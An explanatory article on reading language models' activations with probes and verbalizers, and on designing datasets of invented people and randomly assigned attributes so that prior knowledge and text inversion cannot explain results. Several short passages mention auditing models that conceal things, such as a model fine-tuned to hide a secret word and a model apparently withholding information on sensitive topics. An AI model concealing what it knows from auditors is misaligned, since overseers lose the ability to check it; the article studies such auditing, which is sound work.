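# Using Invented Names and Attributes to Test What Can Be Read from a Language Model's Activations

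## Reading a model's activations, and how prior knowledge confounds it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts how it continues. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in an encyclopedia, so researchers try to work out what a model has learned from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Even a correct result can be hard to interpret. If a method correctly reports that a model links a certain man with Pakistan, that result may come from the model's activations or just from what the man's name suggests. Tests with invented names can help distinguish these two cases.

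### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "My name is Mohammad Aziz" is roughly six tokens, depending on the model. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so six tokens produce 192 activations, or nearly 800,000 numbers.

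Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to the vectors it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the activations after layer $\ell$. The attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately and often supplies facts. Its input, $h'_\ell$, is the vector after the attention step.

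Because each layer adds its output to the activation, the activation at "Aziz" can hold several kinds of information at once. It starts as a vector for the token. Attention brings in the rest of the name, and the MLPs may add any information the weights store about a person with that name. Later layers can cancel what earlier ones added, but they don't have to. So a method that reads this vector might pick up either a fact about Mohammad Aziz or just his name.

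### Probes and verbalizers

The simplest tool for reading an activation is a probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects activations for many people, labels each with the person's country, and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and $g$ picks a country from the resulting scores. High accuracy shows that the country can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses this information.

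A probe can only choose among the labels in its training data. A verbalizer is a second language model that receives activations from the first, the target model, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary words, without being limited to a fixed set of labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer arbitrary questions, such as what a person's favourite food is. They intended the verbalizers for auditing, and one test was to extract a secret word that a target model would hint at but never state.

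Answers are harder to interpret when one model receives both the activation and the question, because reading the activation is then hard to separate from answering the question, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out. The paper proposes using one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer from that text alone. Most verbalizers do not work this way. They also tend to start as copies of the target model because, according to Barez and colleagues, this usually works better than starting from a different model. Each copy therefore starts with everything the target model had learned by then.

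### Four ways to arrive at "Pakistan"

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a target model, that is, trains it further, on biographies in which a man called Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. She then gives the model the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", collects the activations, and hands them to a verbalizer with a question about the man's country. The verbalizer answers "Pakistan". That is correct, and it could have come about in four ways:

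1. The taught association. The biographies changed the target model's weights, and when the model reaches the name it adds something that stands for Pakistan to the activation.
2. The target model's prior knowledge. Names like this one are common in Pakistan, and the model had met plenty of them before it saw any of the biographies. The activation would have pointed to Pakistan without the teaching.
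3. Text inversion. The verbalizer recovers the words "Mohammad Aziz" from the activation and answers from the words.
4. The verbalizer's own prior knowledge. The verbalizer is a language model too, and its general training is enough to suggest a likely country.

The sentence in this example contains a name but no country, so text inversion recovers only the name, and the country comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

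In other cases, either can be enough by itself. Inversion is enough whenever the answer appears in the text. The post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a verbalizer that reports a model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, when the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the point where the researchers took the activation. The publicly released verbalizers that the post examines were trained extensively to do this, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples involved identifying words near a given position.

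The same post describes a case in which the verbalizer may not need the activation at all. The researchers tested whether a Chinese model was withholding information on topics such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The verbalizer's answer was yes, but the verbalizer was a fine-tuned copy of the same model and had learned the same facts. On some of these prompts, its output contained more of this information when the researchers gave it no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference abstract of the work, therefore recommends running the verbalizer without activations as a standard check, and using tasks in which text inversion cannot help.

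Probes have no general knowledge, but their training data can cause the same problem. If most of the South Asian names in a probe's training data are labelled "Pakistan", the probe can learn to predict "Pakistan" for names of that kind. It will then be right about Mohammad Aziz even if the target model learned nothing from his biography.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, re-examined questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The questions concern real facts, such as the currency of the United States. A verbalizer built from Llama-3.1-8B and reading that model's activations got 64% right, averaged over six kinds of fact. The ordinary model also got 64% when given only the text and the question, with no activations. The verbalizer may well have been reading something from the activations, but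 its score on these questions can't establish that it was.

Text inversion does not explain every success. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with three fine-tuned copies of one model, each concealing a different word. All three processed the same user message, and at positions within that message the verbalizer named that copy's word 12% to 25% of the time. Since the text was identical, the differences in the verbalizer's answers must come from what each copy learned in fine-tuning.

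### Which source the researcher wants

The researcher in the Pakistan example wants to measure the association she taught the target model. Because she taught it, she knows the right answer and where the model got it. Reading the target model's prior knowledge would also be a fair achievement, since that knowledge is a real part of the model. But a verbalizer copied from the target model has the same prior knowledge, so a correct answer could have come from either model.

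Li and colleagues frame the issue in terms of privileged information. They count information about a language model as privileged when one can get it by inspecting internal states, such as activations, and cannot get it through black-box access, such as prompting. The term comes from philosophy, where knowledge about an agent's state is privileged if others cannot observe that state directly. (The "privileged access hypothesis" that Barez and colleagues discuss is a different idea: that a language model has an advantage over outside observers in interpreting itself. They find the evidence for it mixed.)

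A taught association does not fit the definition well if the definition is taken literally. The target models in these tests will usually state the association when asked directly, so prompting can reveal it. It is missing only from the short sentence that produced the activations and from the verbalizer's training. This helps the test, because the researcher can ask the target model and confirm that there is something to find. An auditor cannot do this with a model that conceals what it learned, so it matters whether the reading method works in cases where the answer is known.

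### The remedy

If Mohammad Aziz is replaced with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and whose favourite sport is Zephyrball, the target model's prior knowledge should not help, because no one by that name should appear in its earlier training. Gravos is one of the made-up people in PersonaQA, a family of datasets that Li and colleagues built for this purpose. Text inversion recovers the words "Gravos Brixuna", but the name doesn't reveal his country, because the researchers assigned countries arbitrarily. A verbalizer that hasn't been trained on the same biographies has no prior knowledge of the name either. Only the association taught to the target model can therefore produce "Veloria" more often than guessing would. If the test has ten countries and the method has the list, guessing is right one time in ten, so a score means little unless it is compared with that rate.

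The test needs both invented names and arbitrarily assigned attributes. If the names were invented but everyone whose surname ended in "-una" came from Veloria, a probe could learn that pattern from its training examples and apply it to a new name without reading any association. Arbitrary assignment prevents this, much as random labels do in control tasks, an older check on probes. If the assignment were arbitrary but the names were real, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France, prior knowledge would still have an effect, but it would tend to produce wrong answers.

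Invented names also make failure harder to interpret. A verbalizer that never outputs "Veloria" may have extracted nothing from the activation, or it may be unable to name a country absent from its training data.

### Earlier uses of made-up words

Experimenters used invented words to exclude prior knowledge long before language models existed. In the nineteenth century the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory by learning lists of nonsense syllables, so that what he already knew would not help him. But the syllables were not all equally meaningless. When students were later asked whether such syllables meant anything to them, they said yes to some far more often than to others, and people learned some much faster than others.

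The best-known case comes from research on children's language. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko asked whether young children know rules of grammar or have only memorised the forms they hear. A child who says "witches" may just remember the word, so Berko made up words, drew pictures to go with them, and had children complete sentences. One card showed a bird-like creature called a wug, then two of them, and the child had to say what the two were. "Wugs" was the answer given by 76% of preschoolers and 97% of first graders. These children could not have heard the word before, so they must have applied a rule.

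Another pair of Berko's results shows why she needed nonsense words. When the word was "glass", 75% of the preschoolers and 99% of the first graders gave the right plural. Only 28% and 39% did so for the made-up word "tass", which needs the same ending. Anyone testing with real words only would have concluded that nearly all the first graders had mastered this ending. Berko ruled out memory to test whether the children knew a rule. A test with invented names also rules out old memories, but it looks for a new memory, which the experimenter has to teach first because no rule leads from "Gravos Brixuna" to "Veloria".

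Nonsense words entered the study of activations through research on grammar. Probing became popular in the second half of the 2010s, and many early probes tried to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's activations. They often did well, which people took as evidence that the models had learned syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) suspected that the probes were relying partly on the meanings of the words. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on sentences in which many of the words had been replaced with pseudowords of the same grammatical type, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each sentence kept its structure, so a probe that read only syntax should have scored as well as it did on normal sentences.

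Every probe did worse. One kind predicts which words are grammatically linked, and its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat a baseline that had no information about context by 20.4 points, so the activations clearly helped. The other kind predicts how far apart two words are in the grammatical tree. With GPT-2, it now scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour without using the model.

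Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lacked syntax, because the problem might have been the probes, which had been trained only on meaningful sentences. Training the probes on nonsense sentences as well would have made the test fairer, but it would have required more pseudowords than the 1,361 the researchers had.

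## Designing the invented names and attributes

A language model or a short program can now produce thousands of invented names, so the shortage of pseudowords that limited Hall Maudslay and Cotterell is no longer much of a problem. It is harder to make sure that nobody can guess the attributes without reading them from the target model. Li and colleagues built three versions of PersonaQA, and each later version rules out some of the guessing that the previous one allows.

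### The three versions of PersonaQA

Each version describes 72 people and gives every one of them a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Here is one person from each version, without the food:

| | Plain | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
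| Music genre | Classical | Alternative rock | Melodic Fusion |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

In the plain version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, made up the people and gave them countries that suited their names, with other attributes to match. Earlier training text probably never described a Mohammad Aziz with all six of these attributes, but a model can often predict them from the name.

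The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes among the same names. Aziz is now French, his favourite food is an Argentine barbecue and his favourite drink is a South American cocktail. The shuffle therefore separates the attributes from each other as well as from the name. If they had moved together, a model that inferred one could have guessed the rest. A wrong answer can now be informative too, since "Pakistan" would suggest that a verbalizer is relying on the name.

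A model can still get some questions right by guessing common answers. For example, there are only so many well-known sports. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with a Llama model that had never seen the biographies. They asked it each question 32 times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. The model got 19% each of the sports and board game questions right, but only 3% of the country questions and none of the food or drink questions, presumably because there are so many foods and drinks.

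The thirty-two attempts imitate Patchscopes, a verbalizer method that produces one answer for each layer and is scored as correct if any of them is right. With a single attempt, a Llama model got 3% of the sports and none of the board games. The chance level, the score that guessing would reach, therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the labels.

The Fantasy version replaces both the names and the attributes. A Llama model that had never seen the Fantasy biographies scored zero on all six attributes. The score is zero only if the model has to produce the answer itself instead of picking from a list of options.

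Fantasy replaces both the names and the attributes with invented ones, so when a verbalizer fails on it, the cause may be the unfamiliar names or unfamiliar attributes such as "Veloria". A version with invented names and ordinary attributes, in which Gravos Brixuna comes from France and drinks pisco sours, would help separate these causes. The verbalizer could again get some answers right by guessing, but a researcher can measure that and allow for it.

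### Making new strings

Suppose a researcher wants to test a single attribute. She needs 200 invented people and 10 invented drinks, and she wants each drink to be the favourite of 20 people. (Li and colleagues used similar numbers when they extended PersonaQA-Fantasy to train probes: 200 people, and at most ten labels for each attribute.)

A researcher could ask a language model for the names, but language models repeat themselves. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write profiles of fictitious authors. In a trial set of 50 authors, most of the birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and most of the book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The researchers got more variety by fixing details such as the birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, and by taking words for the titles from a list of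 real books.

For bare names, a program that joins random syllables is simpler. Sixty syllables give 3,600 two-syllable words, and 200 people with a first and last name need only 400. Using each word only once is worthwhile because the activations for two people with the same first name are likely to resemble each other for that reason alone. Li and colleagues' examples of Fantasy names include such a pair, Thexyx Lexum and Thexyx Wyryx.

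Next she has to check that the strings are new. She can start with a web search for the exact names, and some open models come with training data that she can search directly. Meta has not published the data behind its Llama models, so no search can be conclusive for those. Li and colleagues describe their Fantasy names and attributes as completely novel but do not report a search. One of their countries is called Lumina, which is also the plural of "lumen" and the name of a car Chevrolet once sold. This doesn't invalidate the test, because nothing about the car reveals who comes from the country, but a verbalizer may produce "Lumina" more easily than a word that was not in its training data.

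Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, used a much stricter check. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, gave the people, places and organisations new names, and had a language model write encyclopedia-like pages about them. They then told a model that each page described something real under a changed name, asked it to identify the real thing, and removed every page it got right. This check cost $188, about half what they spent on language models for the whole dataset.

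Invented facts can also stop being new to models once they are published. TOFU has been public since January 2024, and *ICCU* (2026), which uses it, still treats its facts as absent from pretraining. That assumption was reasonable for models trained before 2024, but the dataset may well be in the training data of newer ones. Inventing new strings for each study avoids the problem, and Gu and colleagues automated their whole process partly so that others could generate new worlds.

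### How the strings split into tokens

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar ones into pieces. "Brixuna" might become "Br", "ix" and "una". Researchers often read the activation at the last token of the name, as Li and colleagues did for their probe and Karvonen and colleagues did in one of their PersonaQA tests. If that token is "una", it is the same for everyone whose surname ends that way, so the activation can identify the person only if attention has brought in information from the earlier pieces.

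The researcher should run the names through the target model's tokenizer before settling on them. Ideally, the names all have about the same number of tokens, and few share a last token.

The drinks need the same care. One way to score a model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the ten drinks, but the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer names tend to come out lower. Maini and colleagues correct for this by using

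$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its number of tokens. Choosing drinks with equally many tokens makes the correction unnecessary.

Another way to score is to search the model's output for the name of the drink. The name must then not appear inside ordinary words, because a drink called "tor" would match "history". When Li and colleagues applied Patchscopes to another model, Ministral, the method scored very slightly above zero on Fantasy because of an accidental match with part of a longer word.

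Invented labels make scoring easier in one respect, because they have no other names that should also count as correct. With the real labels in PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues had to define equivalents for about ten attributes, so that "hockey" would count for "ice hockey" and "Catan" for "Settlers of Catan".

### How many names and labels

If all 200 people had different drinks, a probe could not get a new person right, because that person's drink would not have been in its training data. This is why Li and colleagues used more people and fewer labels to train probes. They also split the people into 160 for training and 40 for testing. The target model has learned the attributes of these 40 held-out names, but the probe has not been trained on them. In the drinks example, the researcher trains the probe on 16 people for each drink and tests it on 4.

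Using fewer drinks would give the probe more examples of each, but would also make guessing easier. With two drinks, a guess would be right half the time, as it is on balanced yes/no questions. Karvonen and colleagues used such questions, for example whether a person's favourite sport is hockey, alongside open ones.

With ten drinks and 20 people for each, one guess is right with probability

$$\frac{20}{200} = 0.10$$

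It makes no difference whether the guesser always names the same drink or varies it. This changes when the drinks are unbalanced. Suppose 65 people like one drink and 15 like each of the other nine. Someone who picks among the ten drinks evenly is still right 10% of the time. Someone who names each drink as often as it occurs does better:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i^2 = 0.325^2 + 9 \times 0.075^2 \approx 0.156$$

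Here $p_i$ is the share of people who like drink $i$. The best strategy is to always name the most popular drink, which is right for 65 of the 200 people, or 32.5%.

The chance level for the unbalanced version should be 32.5%, because a probe can easily learn to favour the most common label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same point about control tasks, where words have random labels. The best classifier for such a task memorises the words in the training data and gives every other word the most common label. A probe that did this here would score 32.5% rather than 10% without using any information about the people in the test.

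The split between training and test sets needs to be balanced too. If the researcher picked the 40 held-out people at random, 18 of the 20 who like a certain drink might end up in the training set and only 2 in the test set. A probe that always predicted this drink, because it was common in training, would then score 5%. If the researcher instead held out exactly 4 people for each drink, the same probe would score 10%, which is chance level.

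Forty people is still a small test. Random guessing gets 4 right on average, but it gets 8 or more right about 4% of the time, so a score below 20% is weak evidence of reading. A verbalizer whose training included none of the 200 people can be tested on all of them, and random guessing would then get 28 or more right, or at least 14%, about as rarely. More sentences about the same 40 people would not help much, because each person has only one favourite drink.

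### Assigning the attributes at random

The name must give no clue to the drink. If $N$ is the name and $A$ the attribute, the condition is

$$P(A = a \mid N = n) = P(A = a) \quad \text{for every name } n \text{ and attribute } a$$

With ten balanced drinks, both sides equal 1/10. These probabilities refer to the random draw. After the draw, each name has one definite drink, which the target model has to learn.

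To meet the condition, she can list each drink 20 times, shuffle the 200 entries with a random number generator, and set them beside an alphabetical list of the names. She should not let a language model choose the pairs, since it may well match drinks to names that seem to suit them. TOFU deliberately matched names to attributes by prompting GPT-4 to base each author's name on place of birth, gender and year of birth.

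Random labels of this kind come from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which Li and colleagues cite as a precedent for their shuffling. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure as drawing a random label for each distinct word, then giving the word that label wherever it occurs. This consistency matters for invented people too, because if Gravos Brixuna preferred different drinks in different biographies, the target model would have no single association to learn.

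Even when drinks are assigned to names at random, a name's spelling can happen to predict its drink. If 20 surnames end in "-una", each drink should get two of them on average, but it would not be unusual for one drink to get five. A probe could learn this pattern and score slightly higher on the held-out names. To check, the researcher can train a classifier on the spelling of the 160 training names and see whether it beats 10% accuracy on the other 40. She can also repeat the experiment with a new random assignment, which is more convincing but takes more work because she has to teach the target model again.

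### Clues that remain in the words

An invented name can show what kind of thing it refers to, as "High Mountain Martini" does for a drink and "Zephyrball" does for a sport. This doesn't matter when a probe chooses among ten drinks, but it does when the options are of different kinds or the scoring gives partial credit. A model that has learned nothing about Gravos Brixuna might still give "a martini" as his favourite drink, and a lenient grader might accept that. A meaningless name such as "brulvane" avoids the problem, but then the biographies have to make clear that brulvane is a drink.

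The biographies can also add clues to a person's attributes. Li and colleagues had language models write them from each person's list of attributes, and the biographies tend to connect the attributes to each other. In one, Thexyx Wyryx lives in a country called Lumina. The favourite dish contains spices found only in Lumina, and the favourite drink, Valley Wine, comes from vineyards in Lumina's valleys. The list did not connect the wine with the country. A model trained on this biography may link Valley Wine to Lumina as well as to Thexyx, so a method that reads only the country from the activation might still infer the drink.

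Whether this raises the score depends on how the researcher combined the attributes. If $C$ is the country, she wants

$$P(A = a, C = c) = P(A = a)\,P(C = c)$$

If ten drinks are spread evenly among the people from Lumina, one in ten of them likes Valley Wine, and guessing Valley Wine for all of them is right 10% of the time, no better than chance. But if only one or two people come from Lumina, as can easily happen in a small dataset with many countries, the country nearly determines the drink. With 200 people, ten countries and ten drinks, the researcher can avoid this by giving each of the 100 combinations of country and drink to exactly two people.

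She can also tell the writing model not to explain where a drink comes from and then search the biographies for sentences that mention two attributes. Testing only one attribute removes most of the problem, but the writing model may still add details that fit the drink's name.

### Testing with an untaught model

Nobody will spot every clue by reading the names and biographies, so the researcher should put the questions to a model that has never seen the biographies, ideally the target model before it was taught them. The model should score about zero on the invented drinks when it answers freely, and about 10% when it chooses from a list of the ten drinks. A clearly higher score means that there is a clue somewhere.

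The untaught model has to answer in the format used in the real test. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models memorise facts, shows why. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write 1,500 documents about them in styles such as news reports and blog posts, and compose 7,500 questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question with and without the relevant document. The researchers removed duplicates and every question that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036 questions.

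As open questions, these had defeated GPT-4o. Yet when the researchers gave them four options each, Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got 31% right before it had seen any of the documents. Random guessing would have got 25%. The likely reason is that many of the wrong options were easy to rule out. One question asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". (Llama did not use every such clue. Its first choice here was "tie".)

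A later result from the same study shows that checking a model that hasn't been taught the invented facts is not enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and withheld the rest. The model's score rose from 32% to 45% on questions about the events in its training and from 31% to 43% on questions about the withheld events. A control model trained only on ordinary web text did not improve. The researchers conclude that the model improved mainly by learning general patterns in the invented documents, which helped it rank the answer options, and less by learning individual facts.

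Something similar could happen with the invented drinks. After training on thousands of biographies, a target model will have learned the ten drinks and could name one of them for anybody. A good control is a second copy of the target model, trained on the same biographies but with the drinks assigned differently. The researcher then scores the copy's answers against the original table. The copy has learned the same names, drinks and biography style, and only the pairings differ, so it should be right about 10% of the time. If it does better, part of the target model's score comes from something other than the associations between names and drinks.

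### Invented facts for other purposes

The other datasets were not designed to test what can be read from activations, and some of their design choices would be mistakes in such a test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid science fiction, including time travel and space travel, because they wanted documents that could pass for ordinary web text. PersonaQA-Fantasy was not written to look realistic, and includes glowing streets and "holographic skyways". Realistic documents are better for studying how models normally pick up facts, but they are more likely to resemble something real, so it takes more work to check that nobody can guess the answers.

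SynthWorlds is meant to separate reasoning from recall. It consists of two sets of 6,290 pages with the same facts and nearly the same sentences, one with real names and one with invented names. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

where $P_R$ is a model's score in the real world and $P_S$ its score in the invented one. When models had to answer without seeing any pages, they scored about 20 out of 100 in the real world and close to zero in the invented one, so nearly all of what they got right came from prior knowledge.

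Gu and colleagues needed their invented world to make sense, so they kept clues that a test with arbitrary assignment would try to remove. The Nile becomes the Lora River, so that readers can still tell it is a river. The city of Vancouver is named after George Vancouver, so if the city becomes Metronis, he becomes Altheon Metronis. Because the facts stay the same, a suggestive name can give away the right answer. If Tokyo were renamed "Torioka", for example, the name would still suggest Japan, which is the correct country. The name would do little harm if a researcher assigned countries at random, because Japan would then usually be wrong.

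Facts can also identify a real person or thing without its name. Gu and colleagues shifted all dates by 39 years and left out physical measurements, since a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest under any name. They nearly missed the chemical element einsteinium, because their program renamed only capitalized words and a page could have said that einsteinium was named after an invented scientist. They removed the pages where this could happen.

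TOFU tests unlearning, which means making a model forget part of what it has learned. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed. It has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each, and the usual task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Maini and colleagues then compare that model with one that never learned about the forgotten authors. The names contain clues to birthplaces, but both models can use these clues, so they should give neither much of an advantage. In a test of activations, a probe could use the same clues to get birthplaces right without reading any learned association between author and birthplace. To use TOFU for such a test, researchers would first have to reassign the birthplaces at random and rewrite the answers to match.

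## Training the associations into the model and checking that they are there

The target model has to learn the table of 200 people and their drinks well enough to use each pairing in a new sentence, because the researcher will read activations from a sentence that was not in the training texts. If she trained it on the table itself, with one line per person ("Gravos Brixuna: brulvane"), it would soon complete those lines correctly but might not be able to use the pairings anywhere else. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorising a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from knowing the fact, which lets a model use it in other contexts as well as reproduce the words.

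The usual solution is to write many different texts about each person. Zucchet and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the finding that models need this variety. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found something similar with invented events. They trained models either on documents in several styles or on the structured fact sheets behind those documents. The models trained on fact sheets memorised them almost at once but improved least on questions about the events. Repetition may be part of the reason, since there were only 100 sheets and each one appeared in training far more often than any document.

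### Two recipes

Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each of their 72 people, for a total of 36,000 texts averaging 375 tokens. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the next token in these texts for 10 epochs (passes through the data), so the model processed 5,000 texts about each person, counting repeats. They estimate that training took 96 GPU-hours per model.

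Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people, because the original was not public. As in the original, they used 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. To vary the texts, they rotated through 15 instructions for biographies and 20 for interviews, such as writing for the subscribers of a lifestyle blog. Every text had to include the name and all the attributes word for word. They trained for only 3 epochs, at five times the original learning rate, using LoRA, which keeps the model's existing weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

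They also formatted each text as a chat in which the user gives the name and the model replies with a biography or interview, so the model always reads the name before the drink. This order matters because fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", a known result that *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. A text that begins "Brulvane is the favourite drink of Gravos Brixuna" would train the model to recall the name from the drink, but the test depends on the model recalling the drink from the name.

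A program can also write the texts by filling in templates. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of how models learn rare facts, generates a new biography each time a person comes up in training. The program puts six sentences in random order and picks one of five templates for each. The texts are repetitive, but a template cannot add a remark about the vineyards the drink comes from, as a language model might.

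### Testing recall

Next, the researcher asks the target model about each person, using prompts that were not in the training texts. If she used a new kind of sentence and the model failed, she would not know whether it lacked the association or was confused by the wording. Zucchet and colleagues therefore split the templates into training and test sets separately for each person. The model may have seen "usual order is" after other people's names, but never after Gravos Brixuna's.

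Li and colleagues had the models complete simple openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". They did this for the 72 people in PersonaQA-Fantasy and again for the extended set of 200 people they made to train probes. The table gives the share of tokens the models got right.

| Attribute | 72 people, untaught model | 72 people, taught model | 200 people, taught model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0% | 86% | 20% |
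| Food | 0% | 67% | 91% |
| Drink | 0% | 54% | 78% |
| Music genre | 0% | 92% | 79% |
| Sport | 0% | 68% | 97% |
| Board game | 0% | 50% | 79% |

The untaught model's zeros confirm that the answers came from the training. The taught models learned much of the material, but not all of it, and the amount varied by attribute. Li and colleagues do not explain the oddly low 20% for countries in the larger set. The same kind of prompt had produced 86% in the smaller set, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole reason for the low figure.

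Counting correct tokens can also make recall look better than it is. If a drink is called "Valley Wine", a model trained on the biographies will probably follow "Valley" with "Wine" even if it hasn't learned whose drink it is. Counting only the first token, as *What the Loss Curve Misses* does, avoids this, but then no two labels should start with the same token. In one version of that study's data, several universities shared a first token, and so did several companies. It is safer to count an answer only if all of it is correct.

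### The ceiling

Recall limits how well any method of reading the activations can be expected to do. Suppose that the target model has learned a share $k$ of the associations and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right each time. The share it gets right is then

$$R = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

If the 200 people were spread evenly over ten countries, $c$ would be 0.10. If the 20% in the table is the share of people the model got right, $k$ is then about 0.11. The model would have learned the countries of about 22 people and would be guessing for the other 178. A perfect reader would recover those 22 and guess the rest, so it would also score 20%. This is the ceiling, and it equals the target model's own score if both are scored the same way.

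A probe that scores lower than another can still be closer to its ceiling, which is the share of attributes the model recalls. When Li and colleagues trained probes on the larger set, the probe for countries got 18% right on held-out names and the probe for sports got 25%. The model recalled 97% of the sports, so the sports probe missed most of what the model had learned. The model recalled few of the countries, so the country probe was already close to its ceiling, and a better probe could hardly have scored much higher. Its 18% therefore doesn't show that countries cannot be read from activations.

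The researcher can partly avoid the problem by recording recall for each person and scoring the reader only on people whose drinks the target model names correctly. She must then recalculate the chance level. Suppose the model has learned the drinks of 100 people, ten for each drink, and answers "brulvane" for everyone else. If about ten of those other people do like brulvane, 110 people pass the check, and 20 of them are brulvane drinkers. Always guessing brulvane is now right 18% of the time instead of 10%. Asking about each person in several ways won't remove the lucky answers if the model gives "brulvane" every time. A better solution is to drop some of the brulvane drinkers at random until the groups are about equal.

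The ceiling is an expectation rather than a strict limit, because a model can hold information that it fails to put into words, and a good reader might find it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, count a model as having latent knowledge of a fact if it gives the right answer at least once in 50 random attempts, even if its most likely answer is wrong. Repeated sampling is therefore a useful addition to the recall check, but with only ten drinks, 50 guesses would nearly always include the right one, so the researcher would have to look at how often each drink comes up.

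Even if a model recalls an attribute well when prompted for it, the attribute may be missing from its activations on other text. Given "Gravos Brixuna's favourite drink is", the model may retrieve the drink only when it reaches the word "drink". Both groups of researchers took activations from the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which does not mention drinks.

### The same facts as yes/no questions

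Karvonen and colleagues found a more puzzling problem with their target models, which got over 80% right on open questions, such as what Maria Silva's favourite sport is, but only about 55% on yes/no questions about the same facts. That is barely above chance. A model that knew 80% of the facts and guessed the rest should have got 90% of the yes/no questions right. A model that knew only 10% would be expected to get 55%.

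The researchers suggest that the activations may not robustly represent the facts, which could partly explain why their verbalizers did rather poorly on this test. If the model produces "hockey" only at the end of a familiar kind of sentence, the activation at the name may contain little about hockey.

But another possible explanation is that producing an answer and recognising one are partly separate abilities. *The Future of Facts* measured both during training and found that they emerge at different times, in the same order across several families and sizes of model. The training format may also matter. In Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, every reply was a biography or an interview, so the model never practised answering yes or no about these people. The researcher can check for this by asking the fine-tuned model yes/no questions about real people. If it now fails on those too, the fine-tuning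 has damaged its ability to answer such questions, and its failure on the invented people is weak evidence about whether it learned the invented facts.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that, for the Llama and Qwen models, the verbalizers did better on the yes/no questions than the target models whose activations they were reading, which suggests that the information was not simply missing. A target model's yes/no score is therefore a poor upper bound on what can be read from its activations, and a low score is not enough reason to reject the model. Researchers should ask in several formats and report all the scores. A model that succeeds in every format is a better subject for the test, because a failure to read its activations is harder to blame on the training.

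### How the associations form during training

Zucchet and colleagues studied how models learn such facts by training small ones, with eight layers and 44 million parameters, from scratch on template biographies. The models went through three phases. They first learned which values were common, such as the cities where people tend to be born. Their predictions of people's attributes then stopped improving for a while. After this plateau, they began to learn which value belonged to whom. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

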